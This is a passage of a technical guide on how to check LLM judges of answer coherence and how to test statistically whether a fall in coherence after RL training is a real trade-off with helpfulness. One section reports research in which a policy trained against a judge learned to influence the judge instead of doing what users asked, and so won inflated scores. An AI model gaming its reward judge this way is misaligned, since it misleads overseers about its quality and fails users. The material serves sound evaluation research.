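| Edit | Judge 1: coherence | Judge 1: correctness | Judge 2: coherence | Judge 2: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
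| Shuffle the paragraphs | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Change the temperature | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Judge 1 separates the two dimensions. Judge 2's coherence score changes with accuracy but barely changes with order. The score would therefore fall if training made answers less accurate but no less clear, and would hardly change if training made them disorganised. For either judge, a change of 0.1 means little if the score for an unedited answer varies by that much from one call to the next.

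Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran an early version of this test with 18 kinds of edits. They used GPT-4 to edit 1,000 short texts, such as summaries, and had people check a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts. The table shows how far three of its scores fell after four of the edits:

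| Edit | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order of sentences | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Add unsuitable connecting words | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Add spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| Contradict the source text | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

GPT-3.5 behaved much like Judge 2. It lowered coherence scores about nineteen times as much for a false statement about the source as for a change in sentence order. GPT-4 detected more of the intended changes, but its scores on unrelated criteria also shifted more. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion gave small and inconsistent improvements.

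These models are now old, and order may matter less in a summary of a few sentences than in a long answer. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often current judges fail this way. Some scorers do respond to order, including the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues described earlier.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, summarise edit tests with two rates. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on text x, and let Tx be the edited text. Invariance is

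$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]$$

over edits that should not change the verdict, and sensitivity is

$$R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]$$

over edits that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A high value of one rate therefore means little without the other. Chen and colleagues point out that tests for biases in judges have mostly measured invariance.

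They applied the method to overclaiming, where a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". Three people independently judged whether each edit had made the claim go further, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority said had the intended effect.

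Seven judges then gave graded scores. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off for turning scores into verdicts that kept at least 90% of verdicts the same after harmless edits. On average, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes they should have detected. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. The judges detected edits that made claims broader (0.383) more often than edits that made claims more certain (0.262).

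The judges did detect some of these changes. They changed their verdicts nearly six times as often after meaningful edits as after harmless ones, where the rate was only 5.5%. A strict cut-off also discards small score differences that a policy gradient could still use.

The invariance figure of 0.945 covers changes in format, style and word order, but not added length, which distorted the UltraFeedback results described earlier. The researchers excluded padding and elaboration because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits changed a claim. The figures also don't transfer directly to coherence, because a coherence judge may need to detect when the parts of a sentence have been reordered, which this study treated as a harmless edit.

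### When surface features predict the labels

Researchers often validate a model judge by showing that it agrees with a labelled dataset. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that agreement a scorer could get without understanding the text. Their predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. These predictors matched 55% to 67% of the preferences between pairs of answers in four public datasets, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure was 67.4%, for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of conversations that researchers often use to test judges.

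A judge with 67% agreement on MT-Bench would therefore have done no better than a predictor that cannot tell whether an answer makes sense. The judge's agreement is convincing only if it clearly exceeds the predictor's. Failing to exceed it doesn't prove that the judge relies on surface features or that the votes are wrong, since people may prefer longer or better formatted answers.

In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer would be correct for 59.7% of pairs. The verbosity penalty that NVIDIA chose using RewardBench may therefore partly reflect this pattern rather than what users want. Surface features predicted the HelpSteer2 ratings much less accurately, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.07 for single answers, compared with 0.30 for MT-Bench. By this measure, HelpSteer2 is better for testing whether a judge evaluates an answer's content.

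### Halo and why correlation does not prove it

The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let an overall impression affect the scores for separate dimensions, and it can hide a trade-off. Suppose training makes answers more helpful but lowers their coherence by 0.3. If the judge's better overall impression adds 0.3 to the coherence score, the score stays the same despite the loss.

A high correlation between two scores is not enough to show halo. Suppose the judge's score on dimension k is

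$$s_k=q_k+h+e_k,$$

where q_k is the true quality, h is an error from the overall impression and e_k is an error specific to that dimension. The scores can have a high correlation even when h is always zero, because answers that are good in one respect are often good in others. Halo shows up in the errors. If h and the separate errors are independent, the errors on two dimensions have a correlation of

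$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where σ_h² is the variance of h and σ_e² that of each separate error. Calculating this requires an estimate of true quality.

Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then measured halo as the average correlation between the parts of the scores that the model couldn't explain. In this pre-registered audit, halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of their size to real relationships between the competencies.

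The comparison with people changed direction when the method changed. At first, Sunkavalli compared the judges' scores on the Portuguese essays with human ratings of English ones, and the judges seemed to show more halo. Eleven of the judges then scored two sets of English essays on the same traits as the trained human raters:

| Essay set | Model judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
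| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters now seemed to show a stronger halo effect than most of the judges. But when Sunkavalli had fitted the statistical model to their scores alone, the values were only 0.00 to 0.26.

A simplified example suggests one reason. Suppose one person gives an essay 4 on every trait, while a second person and all eleven judges give it 2. Averaging the two people's scores puts the essay's quality at 3, so the first person is 1 point above that estimate on every trait. Averaging all thirteen raters' scores lowers the estimate to 2.15 and widens the gap to 1.85 points. The larger gap makes the first person's overall opinion look more like halo, even if that person is right. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people.

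### Judging one criterion at a time

Comparing two ways of prompting the same judge on the same essays avoids some of these problems. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. This supports using separate calls when a study needs to distinguish coherence from helpfulness, but less halo doesn't by itself mean the coherence score is more accurate.

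In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately model judges applied rubrics for medical and scientific questions, taking the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Judging the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. A criterion's position could therefore affect how much a policy learned from it. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

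Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on the two kinds of verdict. Policies trained on separate verdicts scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small. With a strong judge, the cheaper single call may therefore be only slightly less accurate.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call doesn't remove errors that judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language-model judges and two classifiers on nine sets of human-labelled texts. The language models judged either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. In both cases, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded scales.

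### When the judge is the training target

A judge that supplies the reward, unlike one used only for evaluation, changes which answers the policy writes. In the sourdough example, strong optimisation made the rare answer C dominate, and it would do the same for a bad answer that the judge mistakenly gave full marks. A test set might contain no such answer, so the judge could pass the test and still be unsafe to optimise against.

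Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this using scores from a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the rest were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then used each judge as the reward for GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting policies.

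| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

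Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect. Agreement did not predict which judges would work as rewards. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it ended with low scores. Those trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge in the fifth row ended with high scores. All the policies eventually received nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them.

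The high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of one high-scoring policy, they found it had learned to influence the judge instead of doing what users asked. Changing the strong judge's instructions did not correct its scores. The problem also appeared on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs and the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above several much stronger models.

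A stronger judge from outside the training loop can therefore have the same weakness as the judge inside it. One warning sign was that scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A jump like this is a good reason to read some of the answers, although the improvement can be genuine.

A judge's accuracy and its usefulness as a reward can also differ for a less worrying reason. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, but training on them produced policies with higher rubric scores in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO has more groups to learn from. Because those rubric scores came from another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the result doesn't rule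 out the kind of medical answer that scored well with its rubric and poorly without it.

Probing a reward model's hidden states also leaves open whether its reward measures coherence. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict HelpSteer labels, including coherence, from the hidden states of existing reward models. Reward models often did poorly on some dimensions, and those with better overall probing results tended to produce better policies under PPO. But a classifier can find information about coherence in the hidden states that the reward does not depend on.

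### How well judges agree with people

Model judges can match people about as well as people match each other. For six of the datasets in their study, Rao and Callison-Burch could compare each human rater with the average of the others. On four of these, the judges' average agreement with the human labels was higher than the raters' agreement with each other. Weighted kappa was 0.53 for the judges and 0.46 for people on replies in one set of conversations, but 0.18 for the judges and 0.50 for people on learner essays. The comparison slightly favours the judges because the labels they had to match averaged one more rating, which made them less noisy.

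The measure of agreement also matters, because the share of exact matches doesn't show whether a judge can detect changes in quality. On HelpSteer2, a rule that always predicted the same scores matched 60.0% of the human ratings exactly, while the three language-model judges matched 39.2% to 54.6%. That rule couldn't track training, since its scores never change. A judge that is consistently one point too low could match no ratings exactly and still detect every improvement.

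Agreement between judges is weaker evidence. When one of the classifiers was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that both give lower coherence scores may therefore be making the same mistake.

The case for model judges is stronger when the question is narrow. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether a set of instructions contains a failure that would prevent someone from reaching the goal, such as a missing waiting period. The judge also receives a reference procedure. Five model judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of 200 examples. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

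Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-5's verdicts and used it as a reward for GRPO. The share of instructions without a critical failure rose by 10 to 13 percentage points in three models; in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 30.3% to 43.5%. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same outputs. Gemini's verdicts are the better check because the training judge had learned from GPT-5.

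Training also rewarded the policies for staying close to the length of the reference procedure. Without this reward, they wrote as much as 34% to 53% more than the reference and showed large apparent gains, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the judge's preference for length. Average performance on twelve other benchmarks hardly changed or rose slightly. These results make it unlikely that the gains came only from a quirk of the training judge. But the outside judges checked for critical failures, so their verdicts don't show what happened to coherence.

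### Errors in human ratings

Human ratings are also imperfect and can show a halo effect. In early trials for *How2Everything*, annotators sometimes missed clear failures because the instructions they were rating read well. Better training materials, more examples and a selection test raised agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.27 to 0.59.

People's expectations can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with a language model. Some read an accurate description of their model, while others read that it was more or less advanced than it was. Even after the tasks, people who had expected a more advanced model rated theirs more favourably than those who had expected a weaker one. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, and the description had no effect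 on it.

GPT-5 scored that work, so this conclusion also depends on a model judge. However, GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings about as well as people's ratings did with each other. The study also measured impressions of a whole model. Annotators who rate single answers without knowing which model wrote them avoid this bias, but length or fluent writing can still influence them.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

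Each check supports a different claim about a coherence score:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The score is stable | Repeated scoring with the same judge version and settings | The judge may consistently measure something else |
| It responds to coherence | Shuffled answers that people found harder to follow | It may respond to other qualities too |
| It doesn't simply follow accuracy or length | Edits that change only accuracy or length | The judge may react to something the edits didn't cover |
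| It agrees with people | Blind human ratings, compared with surface-only predictors and agreement between people | People may share a bias |
| A gain is more than a flaw in the training judge | Outside judges, together with blind human ratings of the trained model's answers | Both may miss a quality that nobody asked them to rate |

A judge that passes these tests before training may fail them afterwards, because the policy's answers have changed. For example, a judge might notice shuffled paragraphs in a 300-word answer but miss them in a 900-word one. Researchers should repeat the tests on answers from the trained policy. If shuffling those answers no longer lowers the coherence score, a stable score during training is not evidence that the answers stayed coherent.

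## Deciding whether a measured decline is a real trade-off

Even when a judge measures coherence well, a fall in its scores can come from chance, longer answers or a poorly weighted reward. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a reward that mostly favours helpfulness. Helpfulness rises, but coherence, which a model judge scores from 0 to 4, falls. The researcher wants to know whether the model had to lose coherence to become more helpful, or whether one of these other causes explains the fall.

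### Fixing the dimensions and the smallest loss that matters

The researcher first decides which dimensions to compare and how large a loss would matter. In the example, coherence must fall by at least 0.1 to matter. Without a threshold, a very large set of prompts can make a trivial loss look important, and a small set can make a serious loss look like noise.

Choosing the dimensions in advance guards against chance findings. If nothing has changed on five independent dimensions, there is a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. Picking the dimension that fell most also tends to exaggerate the fall. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmful advice changed models' behaviour. In a preliminary run, the average over seven dimensions didn't move, but the share of acceptable answers on one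 of them fell by about 18 percentage points. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that dimension, the fall was 12 points.

The researcher should also keep the same settings whenever the models generate answers, preferably the settings users will have. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models scored about 1 point below its comparison model when it reasoned before answering and 30 points below with reasoning switched off.

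### Scoring both models on the same prompts

The reference model and the trained model each answer the same 400 prompts, and the judge scores every answer. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the reference model's score from the trained model's. The differences average −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these paired differences:

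$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{400}}=0.045,\qquad -0.12\pm1.96\times0.045$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to −0.03, so the fall in judged coherence is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts and answers.

Pairing helps because some prompts are harder for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared difficulty. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the differences would also have a standard deviation of 0.9. Treating the same scores as two unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.064, and the confidence interval would just include zero.

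The calculation assumes that the 400 differences are independent. Several answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the researcher should average them before calculating the interval. Treating related results as independent can make an estimate look far too precise. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Averaging several answers per prompt does reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that it cut the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 4% to between 1% and 2%. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that can also change the average score.

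A null test checks whether the intervals are wide enough. Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer the same questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. On one dimension, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a more consistent judge.

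Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the 400 prompts, this is 0.13. The comparison could therefore easily miss a loss of 0.1, even if the judge agreed perfectly with people.

### Opposite changes can cancel

An average over prompts can hide a large loss. Coherence might have risen by 0.20 on half of the 400 prompts, which ask short factual questions, and fallen by 0.44 on the other half, which ask for long explanations. The average change would still be −0.12. If the two changes were equal and opposite, the average would be zero, and the researcher might conclude that training had no effect.

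The remedy is to divide the prompts into a few groups before looking at the scores, then report an interval for each group. With 200 prompts per group, the intervals in this example would be about 0.08 to 0.32 for short questions and −0.56 to −0.32 for long explanations. Groups chosen after seeing the results need to be tested on new prompts, because some division of the data will nearly always show a difference. The overall average is still useful if the mix of prompts matches what users ask.

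### Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence

To find out whether a different reward would have preserved coherence, a researcher has to compare training runs, but the runs' final checkpoints may have moved very different distances from the reference model. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's KL divergence rose from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, while PPO's settled at around 0.43.

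Two runs that follow the same curve can still score differently if their divergences differ. In the local formula from Choi, Nam and Lee, the leading term grows with the square root of the divergence, so it is about 1.4 times as large at a divergence of 0.10 as at 0.05. A researcher who compared these two points could mistake the gap for a difference between rewards.

Saving checkpoints throughout each run lets researchers compare checkpoints with similar KL divergences. They should calculate the divergence over whole answers, using the same prompts and procedure for every run. Even then, the comparison works best within one training method. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

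Two checkpoints at equal divergence may still differ in helpfulness, so the researcher should also compare checkpoints that gained equally in helpfulness. If one lost less coherence, the other's extra loss was avoidable.

### Controlling for length

Training often changes the length of answers, and judges may react to length itself. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges' scores correlated positively with length, overall and on each quality dimension. Longer answers can reduce coherence, but they can also hide a decline in it if judges score longer answers higher.

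For pairwise comparisons, a common way to correct for length comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that separates the effect of length on the judge's preferences from that of quality, then uses it to predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero. For scores of single answers, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses an ordinary regression with length as one of the variables.

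In the example, the trained model's answers might be 150 words longer on average, and the regression might show coherence scores rising by 0.04 per 100 extra words. The estimated change at equal length would then be −0.12 − 0.06 = −0.18. If scores instead fell by 0.04 per 100 extra words, the estimate would be −0.06. Either estimate is unreliable if nearly all the trained model's answers are much longer, because few pairs then have answers of similar length.

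The main objection to adjusting for length is that length can be part of helpfulness. An answer about collapsing sourdough may be longer because it includes the cause the user needs, and the adjustment then removes some of the real improvement. The adjusted score also estimates how answers would compare at equal length, but users receive them at their actual length. Researchers should therefore report both scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both for a model trained with a length-sensitive reward, which scored 20.40 on hard Arena-Hard prompts before adjustment and 17.30 after. A model trained on quality alone, which wrote much longer answers, scored 16.60 after adjustment.

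A more direct remedy is to put the same word limit in the prompt for both models and score the new answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) recommends stating a limit because many questions have no obvious right length. It also reports that changing only the length instructions moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%, which is a reason not to rely on the regression alone. However, a word limit tests how well the models write under that limit, so scores of their ordinary answers are still needed.

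### Repeating the training run

The interval from −0.21 to −0.03 describes one trained model, not what would happen if the researcher trained again with the same reward and a different random seed, which changes the order of the prompts and the policy's sampled answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted reward against KL divergence by varying the strength of the penalty. The reward did not change steadily along the curve, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training.

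Suppose the researcher trains four more models, and judged coherence changes by −0.02, −0.20, +0.03 and −0.09. Including the first model, the average is −0.08 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.089. With only five runs, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96:

$$-0.08\pm2.78\times\frac{0.089}{\sqrt5}$$

This gives a range of about −0.19 to 0.03. The first model probably scores lower than the reference model with this judge, but it is less clear that the reward usually has this effect. Scoring thousands more answers from the first model would not settle this.

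### Correcting the judge with human ratings

The researcher now checks whether people also find the first model's answers less coherent. People rate both models' answers to 100 further prompts, and the judge scores the same answers. On these prompts, the average fall in coherence is 0.08 larger in the judge's scores than in the human ratings. This gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts.

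Prediction-powered inference combines the many judge scores with the few human ratings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction on a large sample and subtract the average prediction error on a smaller, labelled one. Applied to the paired differences, with J for the judge's and H for people's, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400}J_i+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}(H_j-J_j)=-0.12+0.08=-0.04.$$

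The two samples are independent, so their squared standard errors add:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{400}+\frac{0.8^2}{100}}=\sqrt{0.0020+0.0064}\approx0.092$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.14.

The result doesn't establish whether coherence fell or held. The interval includes zero and some improvement, but it also includes a fall of 0.22, which is more than twice the smallest loss that matters. To support a claim of no important change, Kaplan uses a 90% interval and finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. Here, the 90% interval is about −0.19 to 0.11, so the data rule out only changes larger than about 0.19 in either direction.

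Human ratings account for about three quarters of the uncertainty, so collecting more of them would help most at first. But even unlimited human ratings would still leave a standard error of 0.045 from the 400 judged prompts. With 4,000 judged prompts and 600 rated by people, the researcher could detect a change of 0.1 about 80% of the time.

#### What the correction assumes

The method doesn't require an accurate judge, but it does make assumptions about the data:

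- The human-rated prompts and the judged prompts come from the same population. If people rated only the prompts on which the judge saw a large fall, the average error would be misleading.
- The prompts are independent of one another.
- The researcher fixed the judge and its instructions before using these ratings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that using the same data to train the predictor and correct it produces intervals that are too narrow.

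A researcher can have people rate the most informative prompts first if the probability of choosing each prompt is known, because prompts that were less likely to be chosen can then be given more weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights to rank models. The weighted estimate still depends on what the raters mean by coherence, so it keeps any bias they share.

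Adding a poor judge can make the result less precise than using human ratings alone. If the human differences in the example had a standard deviation of 0.9, the 100 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.090, slightly lower than the 0.092 with the judge included. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets. Under the same assumption, the best weight is about 0.48, which lowers the standard error to 0.076. If the judge's average difference was also −0.12 on the human-rated prompts, the estimate would stay at −0.04, with an interval of about −0.19 to 0.11, so the conclusion would not change.

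#### Why people must rate both models' answers

Measuring the judge's errors only on the reference model's answers and applying the same correction to the trained model may take less work, but it is valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on both. Suppose 80% of answers are coherent both before and after training, and the judge accepts 90% of the coherent ones. It rejects 80% of the reference model's incoherent answers but only 50% of the trained model's, perhaps because those are longer. The judge then accepts 76% of answers before training and 82% afterwards.

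A standard correction uses the judge's error rates to work back from the share of accepted answers to the share that are really coherent. With error rates from the reference model, it gives

$$\frac{0.82+0.80-1}{0.90+0.80-1}\approx0.89$$

for the trained model. The correction has turned a false gain of 6 points into one of 9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the error grows as the denominator, Youden's J, shrinks. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. With such a difference, applying the same correction to both models can rank the worse one higher with high confidence. The paired method above avoids this problem because it measures the judge's error on answers from both models.

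### Varying the reward weights

So far, the researcher has studied one reward. To see whether the loss was avoidable, the researcher trains models with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on coherence, and the rest on helpfulness. The original reward had the lowest of these weights. The researcher repeats each run over several seeds, compares the models at similar KL divergences and collects enough judge scores and human ratings for intervals of about ±0.07. The table gives two invented patterns, with all changes relative to the reference model:

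| Weight on coherence | Trade-off: helpfulness | Trade-off: coherence | Avoidable loss: helpfulness | Avoidable loss: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | +0.41 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.12 |

The first pattern looks like a trade-off, because every improvement in coherence comes with a smaller gain in helpfulness and no run dominates another. In the second, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 raises coherence by 0.17 and leaves helpfulness about the same. The original loss was therefore avoidable, although moving from 0.5 to 0.8 may involve a trade-off. To confirm this, the researcher should calculate paired intervals for the differences between the trained models.

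Training at only three weights leaves gaps in the frontier. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to fill them without more training by averaging the parameters of neighbouring models. In 5 of 10 comparisons with a directly trained model, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. They describe this as no detected difference, which is weaker than showing equivalence. At one weight, the merged model was far from the directly trained one. Researchers can therefore use merging to decide where to look, but they should directly train any model on which their conclusion depends.

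Trying more weights may not be enough either, because a fixed weighted sum can miss balanced policies. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead increases the reward when a checkpoint reaches a combination of scores that no earlier checkpoint matched. On mathematics problems, GRPO with fixed weights that favoured accuracy averaged 0.832 for accuracy, 701 tokens in length and 0.962 for clarity. With the changing reward, the averages were 0.850, 619 and 0.970. These are averages over each method's best checkpoints, so they don't prove that one model beat every other, but they suggest that the fixed-weight runs could have improved on all three measures. With equal starting weights, however, the changing reward lowered accuracy slightly.

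### Refuting a trade-off and proving one

A measured decline is a real trade-off only if no attainable policy keeps the gain without the loss, so a single model that does this refutes the trade-off. If the best of many runs appears to be such a model, the researcher should test it again on new prompts, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

A set of failed attempts cannot prove the claim. Another reward, set of prompts or training method might still succeed. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give an example with a 4-billion-parameter model trained for accuracy and short answers on mathematics problems:

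| Training | Accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy only | 39.91% | 77.84% |
| GRPO, sum of both rewards | 38.99% | 96.39% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% |

DVAO, which gives more weight to whichever reward varies more within a group of answers, did better on both measures than all of the first three rows. Shorter answers therefore did not require the lower accuracy in the second and third rows. Without DVAO's result for comparison, the first three rows look like a trade-off, and a severe one in GDPO's case.

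The result for an 8-billion-parameter model was different. Accuracy was 52.57% when training rewarded accuracy alone, 46.26% with the summed reward and 47.49% with DVAO. DVAO did better than the summed reward on both accuracy and length, so part of the loss was avoidable. The remaining accuracy gap of about five points could be a trade-off or a limit of the methods Jiang and colleagues tried.

Some trade-offs follow from the definitions of the qualities being measured. For example, no model can name sixty different remedies in an answer of at most fifty words. Helpfulness and coherence don't conflict by definition, so evidence for a trade-off between them has to come from repeated failures to improve both. That evidence is stronger when the attempts use different rewards, training methods and seeds, and when the confidence intervals are narrow enough to detect an improvement in both. The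 researcher can then report which policies fell short and at what KL divergence, without claiming that no better policy exists.
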